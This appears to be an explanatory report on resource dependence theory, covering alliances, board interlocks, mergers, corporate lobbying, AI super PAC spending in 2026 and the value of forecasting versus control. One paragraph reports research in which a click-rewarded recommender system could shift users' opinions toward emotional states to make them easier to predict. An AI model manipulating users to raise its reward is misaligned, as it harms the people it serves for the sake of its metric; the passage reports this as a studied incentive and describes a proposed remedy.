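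The results for autonomy are more surprising, since the arrangements that give a firm the most formal control are not those associated with the most autonomy. Drees and Heugens attribute this to flexibility, because a firm can leave an alliance fairly easily, while a merger or joint venture ties up capital and makes it harder to work with other partners. The simple correlation between mergers and autonomy is slightly positive (0.06) and disappears only in the full model, so the evidence suggests that mergers bring little or no gain in autonomy.

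It is also doubtful that these studies measured autonomy in the theory's sense. Their measures included cash on hand, independence from government and whether managers or founders controlled the firm. A firm with plenty of cash may attract alliance partners more easily, in which case the alliance didn't create the autonomy. Firms that depended more on others also had more autonomy, with a coefficient of 0.20, which is the opposite of what resource dependence theory predicts. Large networks of partners may bring both dependence and autonomy, or the measures may be too crude. Either way, the 0.21 for alliances is weak evidence that an alliance frees a firm from its partner's demands.

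The link to profit is even weaker. Autonomy has a positive association of 0.12 with performance. Multiplying this by the 0.21 association between alliances and autonomy gives an indirect gain in performance of about 0.025. The indirect gain from shared directors is about 0.023, but their direct association with performance is negative, at −0.13.

Drees and Heugens also found no difference between power imbalance and mutual dependence, each of which had an average effect of 0.10. This seems to contradict Casciaro and Piskorski's 2005 result, but it doesn't refute that result for mergers, for two reasons. The meta-analysis pools mergers with alliances and shared directors, which a strong partner can accept without giving up its independence. It also pools measures that don't match the definitions very well. For example, Drees and Heugens count Finkelstein's measure, the share of one industry's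 trade that goes to another, as mutual dependence, although it captures only one side's dependence. Still, the meta-analysis gives no sign that the 2005 result extends to arrangements other than mergers.

The meta-analysis measures dependence, not uncertainty, which is a more important limitation for the choice between forecasting and control. A firm that needs a perfectly reliable supplier could get the same score as one that needs an erratic supplier. The results show that firms respond to dependence, but not whether a better forecast would have satisfied them.

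### Shared directors rarely come from the powerful partner

A board interlock exists when one person sits on the boards of two organizations. In resource dependence theory, a firm uses interlocks to co-opt the parties it depends on. Pfeffer and Salancik found that industries that traded more with each other also shared more directors, which fits the theory, but studies of individual firms support it less.

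If a shared director helps two firms manage their dependence, they should replace the link when that director dies or retires. Research by Palmer and others, which Scott and Davis review, found that American firms in the 1960s rarely did, and that the amount of constraint between the two firms made no difference. Ties to banks and other financial institutions followed a different pattern.

By the 1990s firms had largely stopped putting their business partners' executives on their boards, if they had ever done so on a large scale. In a count of 786 large American firms in 1994, no more than 4% of manufacturers had an executive of a major buyer or supplier on the board, and one in twelve had an executive from one of the hundred largest banks. This is probably because a supplier's executive would see the manufacturer's costs and plans and could use them in the next price negotiation. Directors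 also have a legal duty of loyalty to the company whose board they sit on, which is hard to combine with a job at its supplier.

The 0.19 in the meta-analysis may mean that firms with many shared directors have more autonomy, but given these findings, few of those directors seem to come from the suppliers and customers that the firms would most want to influence. The added autonomy could come instead from advice, or from news about how other companies handle similar problems. Causation could also run the other way, with secure and respected firms attracting directors who are in demand elsewhere.

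### Making rivals predictable

The manufacturer's sales depend partly on its rival's prices and output. The most direct remedy for this dependence is a horizontal merger, in which one competitor buys another. This removes one independent decision-maker from the market and leaves customers and suppliers with fewer alternatives.

Davis and Cobb report that early studies found mergers within an industry to be most common at medium levels of concentration. Counting the pairs of competitors helps explain why. Forty competitors form 780 pairs, and a merger between two of them eliminates 39, or 5%. Four competitors form six pairs, and a merger eliminates half of them. A merger therefore does little to reduce competitive uncertainty in a market with many firms. It would reduce it much more in a market with very few, but antitrust authorities are likely to object, and the firms may be able to coordinate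 without merging.

That kind of coordination is called tacit because the firms never discuss it. Suppose the manufacturer and its one rival each earn 10 a year at a high price. If the manufacturer cuts its price, it earns 18 a year until the rival follows, and then each earns 4. If the rival takes a year to respond, the manufacturer gains 8 in the first year and loses 6 in every later one, so it is worse off overall by the third year. If the rival responds within a month, the manufacturer is worse off before the end of the quarter. Each firm can then expect the other to keep its price high, though neither has promised to. An AI agent that sets prices could respond even faster.

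This works only if firms can see what their rivals do. When customers negotiate private discounts, a manufacturer that loses sales can't tell whether its rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. If it mistakes a recession for undercutting, it may start a price war. A cartel, in which competitors explicitly agree on prices or divide up the market, reduces this danger because its members can exchange sales figures. But courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so members still have to watch for cheating.

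Scott and Davis cite evidence from Pfeffer and Salancik that tacit coordination is harder still when there are many competitors, and that firms are then more likely to form trade associations. But an association can't legally fix its members' prices.

Antitrust law roughly follows the line between forecasting and control. A manufacturer may study a rival's published prices, hire analysts to predict the rival's next product and adjust its own plans, but it may not fix prices with the rival. American law has also barred competitors from sharing directors since 1914. Early studies did find shared directors between "competitors", but Davis and Cobb note that these findings probably reflected broad industry codes. The code for chemicals covered DuPont, the drug company Merck and the cosmetics company Avon. Still, the ban has not been fully effective. In October 2022, seven directors resigned from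 the boards of five companies under pressure from the Justice Department.

When the law blocks one way of controlling rivals, firms often turn to another. The Sherman Act of 1890 restricted cartels, so competitors could no longer agree on prices, but it left them room to merge. Dobbin and Dowd (2000) cite Roy's finding that the ban on cooperation contributed to a massive wave of mergers between 1898 and 1903.

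A century later the substitution was less clear. Drees and Heugens estimate that dependence led American firms to more alliances, joint ventures and shared directors after the government issued new merger guidelines in 1992, but to about as many mergers as before. Firms therefore seem to have added the other arrangements without giving up mergers, although Drees and Heugens describe a flight from mergers into alliances and joint ventures. Mergers also became less profitable, which Drees and Heugens attribute to tighter rules. Comparing the two periods can't establish that cause, since much else changed in the 1990s, including a general boom in alliances.

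Rivals may want to coordinate on things other than price. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

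Forecasting can be hard to separate from control when rivals speak in public. For example, an AI developer that wants to slow down for safety reasons has to worry that its competitors will overtake it. If they announce that they favour a slowdown, it can predict their behaviour a little better. If each company promises to slow down on condition that the others do, they are changing one another's behaviour. Both the announcements and the promises could make rivals more predictable, and both could serve the public or the companies' profits.

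### Partners react to mergers

Most research on resource dependence assumes that a firm's partners don't react when it rearranges its relationships. Rogan and Greve (2014), in *Resource dependence dynamics*, tested this assumption on advertising agencies. They found that when two agencies merged, the merger caused clients that had been using both to withdraw. Reactions differed by agency and client characteristics. Rogan and Greve had predicted that these reactions would depend on the client's alternatives, the value of the relationship and its history.

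Emerson's account of power explains why a client might leave. While the agencies were separate, the client could threaten to move its work from one to the other. The merger removes that alternative, so the client becomes more dependent even though prices and service haven't changed. It can restore the balance by moving part of its business to a third agency. If the client had been spending 10 with each agency, the merged agency may expect to keep the 20 and bargain from a stronger position, but it will keep only 10 if the client moves one account.

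Advertisers also dislike sharing an agency with a competitor, which would be another reason to leave after a merger. But this explanation works less well for clients that had hired both agencies, because they already shared an agency with every client of the merged firm. A better alternative is that these clients hired two agencies to get two sets of ideas and no longer expect to get both after the merger. They would then leave because the service had become less valuable, whether or not they worried about power.

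In *How shared interests can break mergers*, Greve writes that a client may not want a deeper relationship with an agency because it sees the agency as trying to gain power. He also describes research in which agencies that merged because they shared clients later lost more clients and billed less per client, even though both firms already knew those clients.

Rogan, in *Too close for comfort*, found that clients with closer ties to their agency were generally less likely to leave after an acquisition. A client that trusts the people it works with may worry less that they will use their new position against it. But the merging firms can't fully rely on this trust, because an acquisition may also drive away the staff the client trusted.

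A merger can therefore replace one uncertainty with another. Before the merger, each agency had to guess what the other would bid for the client's work. Afterwards, the merged agency has to guess whether the client will stay, and it has more at stake with that client than either agency had before. A manufacturer that buys its supplier could face the same uncertainty if the supplier's other customers compete with the manufacturer, because they may look for a source it doesn't own. A firm can be most confident that its partners will stay when they have nowhere else to go, but antitrust authorities are most likely to block mergers that leave customers without alternatives.

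## Can firms control the governments that regulate them?

Firms can influence governments, but in the United States, where most of the research was done, their influence on policy is usually weak and rarely shows up in their profits. Firms in regulated industries seem to benefit more from politics than other firms.

The manufacturer can't buy its regulator the way it could buy a supplier. In a chapter of *The External Control of Organizations* on the "created environment", Pfeffer and Salancik argued that a firm in this position tries to use the government's power to make its environment more favorable.

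A firm can get things through law that it can't get through trade, because a contract binds only those who sign it. Suppose the manufacturer wants every product in its market to pass a costly safety test, so that no competitor can undercut it by skipping the test. It could ask its rivals to sign an agreement, but any rival that refused would gain customers, and a firm founded next year would not have signed. A statute would bind all of them, and the government would pay to enforce it.

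### How firms try to influence officials

Firms lobby by giving officials information and arguments. The manufacturer, for example, can tell the regulator what a new standard would cost. But many firms work through hired lobbyists, and *But the Emperor has no clothes!* (Hadani and Schuler, 2025) points out that these lobbyists balance their own needs against their clients'. A lobbyist paid a monthly fee has little reason to tell the manufacturer that a bill is harmless.

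American companies may not give their own funds directly to candidates for federal office, so many set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from people such as employees and shareholders. Companies can also give unlimited amounts to "super PACs", which run their own advertisements and may not coordinate them with candidates. The Mercatus Center, a policy research group, reports that firms are more likely to form PACs if their industry is highly regulated or they depend on government contracts, as resource dependence theory would predict. It also reports that research on contributions and votes in Congress gives little support to the view that contributions work like bribes. Contributions may do more to help a firm's lobbyists get heard by legislators.

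A firm that depends on government contracts may invite a former senator or cabinet member onto its board. Davis and Cobb say such firms hope to gain contacts and to look legitimate.

A trade association spreads the cost of lobbying among its members, but each member would prefer the others to pay. Suppose a rule change is worth $1 million to each of forty equal firms and costs $5 million to win. No firm would pay for it alone, although together they would gain a net $35 million. If one firm had a quarter of the market and received $10 million of the benefit, it would gain even if it paid the whole bill. Large firms therefore have more reason to act in politics on their own. Davis and Cobb add that size may help a firm get government support, and that some American financial institutions had grown too big to fail.

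The safety test could help the manufacturer, even though it has to pay for it, by adding more to the unit costs of smaller rivals. If the test costs $2 million, it adds $2 per unit for a manufacturer that sells a million units and $40 per unit for a rival that sells 50,000. Hadani and Schuler cite research by Callander and others on firms that use political power to remove competition. In that account, the firms become less efficient than they would have been if they had invested more in their business.

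### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave up

Selznick's 1949 study shows how bringing in an outside group can harm an organisation. The American government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve the region's land. The agency needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their county advisers, who had close ties to the better-off farmers and their main lobby, the Farm Bureau.

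These allies helped protect the TVA, including its more controversial electricity programme, and in return they gained a say in its policies. The agency retreated from its plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. It also sided with its allies against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers.

Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which an organization publicly shares responsibility but keeps the power, from informal co-optation, in which it gives a strong outside group real influence. A regulator that appoints the manufacturer to an advisory committee and ignores its advice is using formal co-optation. The manufacturer may then share the blame for a rule it couldn't change. The TVA's co-optation of farm interests was informal, because they gained real influence.

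The TVA was a government agency that co-opted private interests, while resource dependence theory mostly applies co-optation to firms. The comparison is weakest when a firm appoints a former official to its board. A banker on the manufacturer's board still works for the bank, but a retired senator no longer votes in the Senate, so the manufacturer gets the senator's contacts and knowledge without co-opting the Senate itself.

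### Do firms want favours or predictability?

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of what firms want from regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Later writers call this regulatory capture. An industry might want cash, a ban on new competitors, restrictions on substitutes or fixed prices. Stigler expected that it would usually prefer the ban on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major carrier to start since 1938.

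Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, and railways wanted to keep them off the roads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and to set lower limits where railway journeys were short, so trucks competed more directly with trains. This fits the idea that rules depend on the strength of the interest groups involved.

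According to resource dependence theory, firms go into politics at least partly to make the government predictable. A manufacturer might accept a standard that costs it money if the standard will still apply in ten years. The desire for predictability is hard to tell apart from the desire for profit because many laws serve both. For example, a ban on new competitors raises the manufacturer's prices and also makes its market more predictable.

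Researchers could test whether a firm wants favours or predictability by studying its response to a bill that makes policy more certain but worse for the firm. Suppose a manufacturer faces an even chance of no new rule, which costs it nothing, and a strict rule, which costs it 100, so its expected cost is 50. Congress then considers a bill that would settle the matter permanently at a cost of 60. A firm that wants favours should oppose the bill, but one that wants predictability may support it. The bill would have to burden the firm's rivals no more than the firm itself, since otherwise the firm could recover the 60 by taking their customers. Researchers would also have to subtract whatever the firm saves by designing its product only once. If the firm supports the bill even though it would still lose money after these savings, its support would be hard to explain with Stigler's theory.

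The available evidence is less decisive. Hill, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants and Effects of Corporate Lobbying*, found that firms with more to gain from favourable policy lobby most actively. They could be seeking favours or certainty, since a firm with much to gain from a good rule often has much to lose from a bad one. *A Meta-analysis of the Impact of Corporate Political Activity on Firm Outcomes* (2012), which pooled 74 studies, found that political activity seems to work better at maintaining policy than at changing it. That would suit firms that want stability, but also firms defending favours they already have. The difference could also arise because it is easier to block a bill than to pass one in most legislatures.

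### Does political activity pay?

Hadani, Bonardi and Dahan (2017), in *Corporate Political Activity, Public Policy Uncertainty, and Firm Outcomes*, pooled 93 American studies, working papers and books. They found that firms' political activity has only a weak effect on public policy and at best a weak direct effect on how well the firms do.

They point to two uncertainties that could explain this. A firm may not get the policy it wants (response uncertainty, in Milliken's terms), and it may misjudge what the policy will do for it (effect uncertainty). An example with invented numbers shows how these reduce the return on lobbying. Suppose the manufacturer thinks a new law would be worth $100 million, and lobbying raises the chance of the law from 40% to 45%. Lobbying is then worth $5 million. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the law would instead cost the manufacturer $50 million,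 the law is worth $70 million on average and the lobbying only $3.5 million.

*In Search of El Dorado* (Hadani and Schuler, 2013) studied 943 large and medium-sized American companies between 1998 and 2008. Firms that invested more in politics had worse market performance, and those whose political investments had accumulated over time also had worse accounting results. Firms with former public officials on their boards did worse on the stock market than other firms but had similar accounting results. The sample included 72 such firms, according to Claims Journal's *Study: U.S. Corporate Political Efforts Don't Guarantee Returns* (2012).

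In regulated industries, by contrast, politically active firms had better market performance. Hadani told Claims Journal that political spending makes financial sense only for a regulated firm that keeps it up for many years. This fits resource dependence theory, since a government has the most power over firms, such as utilities, that need its permission to operate or set prices. In their 2025 article, Hadani and Schuler describe a study by Holburn and Vanden Bergh in which politically active utilities got more favourable decisions on their mergers. The study did not measure whether those decisions were profitable.

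The 2013 findings are correlations, and poor performance may lead to political spending rather than result from it. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Do Losers Win in Washington?*, a post on an advocacy group's blog, raises the possibility that declining industries lobby more. A company that is losing customers may ask the government for help, and a researcher would then find political spending and poor performance together even if the spending helped the company.

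Shapiro and Dowson (2012), in *Corporate Political Spending*, reviewed the negative studies and concluded that they fail to establish any harm to shareholders. Other studies report large gains. Sonecon's *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012), a consultancy report, cites an article in which each extra dollar of lobbying was associated with $6 to $20 in new tax benefits, and a working paper in which a dollar was associated with $24 to $44 in extra income. If spending really caused returns this large, firms should keep spending more until the return fell, but most spend very little on politics compared with their revenue. It is more likely that firms lobby hardest when they already have a good chance of a tax break, or that they would have earned much of the extra income anyway.

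Very close elections get around part of this problem because luck largely decides whether a firm's candidate wins. A study described in Kellogg Insight (2017), a business school's magazine, used such elections to measure what firms gain from contributions. Jörg Spenkuch, one of the researchers, said that contributing might be a good investment but a very small one, with both the cost and the return well under a million dollars. Spenkuch also noted that the most powerful politicians, such as the heads of important committees, usually win easily, so close elections leave them out, though firms might gain more from them.

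Hadani and Schuler returned to the subject in 2025, using data on more than 2,200 firms from 1998 to 2018. They tested the claim, popular in business schools, that firms do best when they combine political activity with market activities such as research, marketing and acquisitions. Most combinations either had no effect on market value or lowered it. A few were associated with small increases, especially the combination of research spending and "revolving door" ties, meaning executives who had moved between the firm and the government. With so many combinations tested, a few positive results could be due to chance.

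Firms may keep spending on politics because their managers benefit personally, for example by meeting powerful people, while the shareholders pay. Hadani and Schuler favoured an explanation of this kind in 2013. Firms may also find it hard to stop once they have opened a Washington office. Or they may spend defensively. If the manufacturer and its rival each pay $1 million to cancel out the other's lobbying, neither gains, but either would lose by stopping alone.

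Political spending could also be a kind of insurance. Insuring a house leaves people poorer on average but protects them from losing everything. Similarly, lobbying to avoid a ruinous rule may slightly lower the manufacturer's average profit while making its profits steadier. The manufacturer's managers, who depend on a single job, would value that steadiness more than shareholders who own small stakes in hundreds of companies. Studies that compare average performance can't detect this benefit, so researchers would need to check whether politically active firms have fewer very bad years. If they do, that would also be good evidence for the resource dependence reading.

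### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors tried to influence their future regulators in the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, a network funded largely by the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president and his wife, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

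Industry groups and safety groups both spent heavily on candidates who lost, though Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry groups did poorly and the safety groups did very well. Leading the Future, an industry group, lost its largest bet on a competitive general election in South Carolina, where two groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent mocked her as "Data Center Darline". Public First, a safety group, spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, though Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner also campaigned on AI safety.

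These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Victories are also weak evidence, because groups often support candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

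Losing may still have reduced the industry's power, because a super PAC's threat to spend against a politician works best when nobody has seen such spending fail. White argues that much of the crypto groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less than before.

Leading the Future's main demand, a single light national rulebook, reflects both motives. Light rules would be a favour to AI companies, and a single set would spare them from having to follow and predict the laws of fifty states. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and overrides fewer state laws than the industry wants. A strict national law that overrode all state laws would better test which motive matters more. If the network supported that law over a patchwork of milder state laws, its donors would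 probably care most about predictability.

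## When does control beat forecasting?

Control beats forecasting when a firm can secure a good outcome for not much more than a forecast would cost. If the firm can only make events steadier, a good forecast is usually worth more. A firm doesn't need to see far ahead to use control, as long as it can watch what happens and correct problems quickly.

### What a clairvoyant or a wizard would be worth

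Decision analysts, who advise people on choices with uncertain results, put a price on both information and control. The value of information is the most a decision maker would pay to learn a variable's value before acting, and the value of control is the most they would pay to set it. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) describes the seller of information as a clairvoyant and the seller of control as a wizard. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits Ronald Howard with introducing the value of information in 1966 and Shachter with introducing the value of control twenty years later.

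Suppose the manufacturer's profit u(d, x) depends on its own decision d and on an outside variable x, such as the cost of an input. Let E stand for the average over the values that x might take, weighted by their probabilities. The best the manufacturer can expect is then:

Without help: max over d of E[u(d, x)]

With a perfect forecast: E[max over d of u(d, x)]

With perfect control: max over d and x of u(d, x)

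A perfect forecast of the outside variable x lets the manufacturer make its best decision for each value of x, so its expected profit is the average of the profits from those decisions. With perfect control, it can choose the value of x that gives the largest of those profits. The largest can't be smaller than the average, so perfect control is never worth less than a perfect forecast if both are free. They are worth the same only if the manufacturer, once it has adapted, would be equally well off under every possible value of x.

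This argument assumes that the manufacturer can set x without disturbing anything else and that x isn't its only clue to something it can't observe, but either assumption can be false.

### The manufacturer's numbers

Suppose the manufacturer sells a product for 25 a unit and must decide whether to make it before learning what an input will cost. The input has a 60% chance of costing 10 and a 40% chance of costing 30, so it costs 18 on average and the manufacturer expects a profit of 7 if it goes ahead. With a perfect forecast, it makes the product only when the input costs 10, earning 15 in 60% of cases, or 9 on average. If it can set the cost at 10, it earns 15 every time. Compared with the original expected profit of 7, the forecast is worth 2 a unit and control is worth 8.

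A contract that fixes the cost at its average of 18 would be a weaker kind of control. The manufacturer would then earn 7 for certain, which is what it expected to earn anyway. A firm that cares only about average profit should pay nothing for this contract.

The second column of the table repeats the exercise with costs of 2 and 42, which have the same probabilities and the same average.

| Expected profit per unit | Cost of 10 or 30 | Cost of 2 or 42 |
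|---|---|---|
| No help | 7 | 7 |
| Perfect forecast | 9 | 13.8 |
| Cost set at its lower value | 15 | 23 |
| Cost fixed at 18 | 7 | 7 |

The wider spread raises the value of the forecast from 2 to 6.8, because the manufacturer can now avoid a loss of 17 and make the product very cheaply when the input costs 2. Fixing the cost is still worth nothing, and a manufacturer that already had the forecast would lose 6.8 a unit by signing the contract. Firms that forecast well and can stop production freely should therefore prefer a volatile market. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which uncertainty alone makes firms want stability.

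Steadiness becomes valuable when a large loss could bankrupt the firm. Suppose the manufacturer has promised deliveries to its customers and must make the product even when the input costs 42. A forecast may give the manufacturer time to arrange a loan, but it will still take the loss. If the loss bankrupts the firm and destroys future profits worth 30 a unit, the manufacturer's expected result falls from 7 to −5, whereas with the contract at 18 it stays at 7.

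Control is also valuable when planning is expensive. Suppose the cost is again either 10 or 30, and the manufacturer spends 3 a unit on spare cash and alternative schedules so that it is ready for either. Its expected profit falls to 4 without a forecast and 6 with a perfect one. If the cost is fixed, the manufacturer needs only one schedule and earns 7, so even the weaker kind of control beats a perfect forecast in this case.

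### The price at which the choice flips

In the narrow case, the manufacturer should choose control if it costs less than 8 a unit and at most 6 more than the forecast. For example, a forecast that costs 1 leaves a profit of 8. Control is the better purchase if it costs 6.5, which leaves a profit of 8.5, but not if it costs 7.5, which leaves only 7.5. In the wide case, control can cost up to 9.2 more than the forecast.

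Control earns the manufacturer more than a forecast does, by the profit in the good case multiplied by the chance of the bad case (15 × 0.4 = 6). Both prevent a loss in the bad case, but only control replaces it with the good-case profit. A higher cost in the bad case therefore doesn't increase control's advantage. If that cost were 60 instead of 30, the manufacturer would still earn 9 with a forecast and 15 with control, because it would produce nothing when a high cost was forecast. Control's advantage grows when the warning comes too late or the firm can't act on it.

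Real forecasts and real control are also imperfect. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) warns that a perfect intervention can be worth a lot when a slightly imperfect one is worth little, and proposes a scale from 0 to 1 for an intervention's quality. In the narrow case, for example, the manufacturer's forecast is useful only if it is right more than about 82% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, the manufacturer should ignore it, because when it predicts the high cost, acting on the false alarms would lose slightly more profit overall than acting on the correct warnings would save.

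Control loses value more gradually in this example. If the manufacturer can only raise the chance of the low cost from 60% to 70%, perhaps by helping the supplier improve its plant, it expects a profit of 9, the same as with a perfect forecast. In the wide case, it would have to raise the chance to 77% to match a perfect forecast.

The supplier's owners may ask for the full value of control when they sell the company. Suppose the input always costs the supplier 10 to make, and it charges 10 except in the 40% of cases when shortages let it charge 30. The supplier then earns an average profit of 8 a unit, so its owners will want at least 8 a unit for the company. The manufacturer should pay no more than that for control of the cost. A forecast priced below 2 would be a better purchase, unless owning the supplier brought some further gain.

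### Setting the wrong variable

Knowing a variable can be useful even when setting it is not. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a firm that must choose its inventory using only a forecast of demand. If a wizard made the forecast read "highest demand", the firm would gain nothing, because its customers would buy no more than before. It would do better to pay the wizard to improve the forecast's quality. Raising the quality to its highest level would be worth as much as clairvoyance about demand.

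Setting a variable can also change other things. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. He had in mind the value of control over wealth alone, with the rest of his life unchanged. Similarly, a manufacturer that forces its supplier to charge 10 could get its low cost but also set off a strike over wages at the supplier.

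Learning that a variable will have the value you want is different from being able to choose that value. People who could choose to pay no income tax would be richer, but learning that they will pay none probably means they have lost their jobs.

Everitt and colleagues argue that a decision maker has a reason to act on a variable only if it could benefit from a change in that variable and its decisions can cause the change. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for users' clicks. The system could benefit if its users had started with different opinions, but it can influence only the opinions they hold after it shows them posts. Everitt and colleagues note that more emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. It would then be changing its users to make them easier to forecast, whereas Arrow's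 firm bought a supplier to learn about prices it couldn't change.

One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so changing a user's opinions would bring no reward. This depends on the separate model predicting those preferences accurately, without including the effects of posts the user has already read.

### How much prediction does control need?

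A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heater on or off. This method, called feedback, works even against disturbances nobody foresaw, such as an open window, because the thermostat reacts to the temperature whatever the cause. The main weakness of feedback is that it works poorly when actions take a long time to have an effect. If new parts take six months to arrive, a manufacturer that orders more whenever its stock is low may keep ordering long after it has ordered enough.

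The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control systems, described another limit in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If the manufacturer faces twelve kinds of disturbance with three responses, and no response produces the same result for two different disturbances, it can't reduce the possible results to fewer than four. To get steadier results, a firm has to find more responses or face fewer disturbances, but the law doesn't require it to foresee which disturbance will come.

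In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant made a stronger claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their theorem proves less. As stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it applies only to the simplest regulators among those that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Such a regulator must be a simplified copy of the system, in which states that need the same response count as one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem doesn't cover good regulators that are more complicated than necessary.

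The theorem also measures success by how steady the outcome is, so a heating system that reliably keeps an office at 5 degrees does as well as one that keeps it at 20. But the level matters too. For the manufacturer, a steady cost of 18 was far worse than a chosen cost of 10.

Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They take the joint states of an agent and its environment and mark some as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a group of good states that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with it in that group. For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can treat "heater on" as a belief that the temperature is in that range. The theorem shows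 that beliefs defined this way always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open also counts as a good regulator, but it has only one internal state, so its supposed belief never changes. A detective has more substantial beliefs, which change as clues rule out suspects. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers should always start by building a model of the system they want to regulate, because a regulator as simple as a doorstop can work without one.

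Longer tasks do require real prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can reach many different goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. They proved that anyone who can see how such an agent acts on enough goals can work out approximately how its environment behaves. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. A competent agent picks the one more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal the probabilities. The error in any estimated probability P is at most

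√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 steps, and about 0.06 if it can handle 201.

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, an observer can learn nothing useful about the environment's probabilities from its choices, even if those choices are perfect. A competent agent may know little about rare events, since it can succeed most of the time without knowing their odds. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes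 both assumptions, though an observer can extract only a less accurate model from an agent that acts at random.

A firm that can keep adjusting needs less foresight than its long-term plans suggest. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2018) modelled a decision maker that tries to stay close to a moving target, such as the best level of output as prices change. Each period, its payoff falls by half the squared distance from the target, plus an amount proportional to the square of any change it makes. One large change therefore lowers its payoff more than several smaller changes that add up to the same amount, which gives it a reason to look ahead.

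Even so, the distant future may matter little. Suppose changing output by some amount costs as much as missing the target by that amount, and the decision maker values next year's results at 95% of this year's. Millner and Heyen's formula then puts 39% of the weight on the current level of output, 39% on this year's expected target, 14% on next year's and only 8% on all later ones. They conclude that short-run forecasts can matter much more than long-run ones, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The decision maker can adjust to later years as they get closer, using short-run forecasts made then.

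The model assumes that the decision maker can't influence the target and can always move at some cost, so it fits a firm choosing its weekly output better than one choosing where to build a factory. When a firm can't reverse a decision, later forecasts are of little use, and it has more reason to want control over what happens afterward.

### Why nobody can predict a game of pinball

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts can fail even when the system is simple. Heninger (2023) worked this out in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for an idealized pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are at least 5 centimetres long.

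Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved side of a disk at slightly different points, and so at slightly different angles. The difference in angle is at least the distance between the paths divided by R, and the bounce doubles it. After the balls have crossed the gap, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

2L / R = (2 × 5) / 2 = 5

The error therefore grows about fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns the width of an atom into 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it. Players can't place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, so they can't predict its path beyond about 12 bounces.

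Better instruments extend the forecast only slightly. A camera five times as precise adds one bounce, and one 25 times as precise adds two. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe these as logarithmic returns and argue that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could predict. They add that a chaotic system's statistics are sometimes predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, but historical records show that January is usually cold.

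Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and repeat. They avoid the disks, where the motion is chaotic, so they rarely need to predict 12 bounces. This suggests that a player who can't predict the ball can still plan a strategy that performs consistently well, although Heninger argues the opposite. Some writers on AI expect any planner to have a similar bias against chaos.

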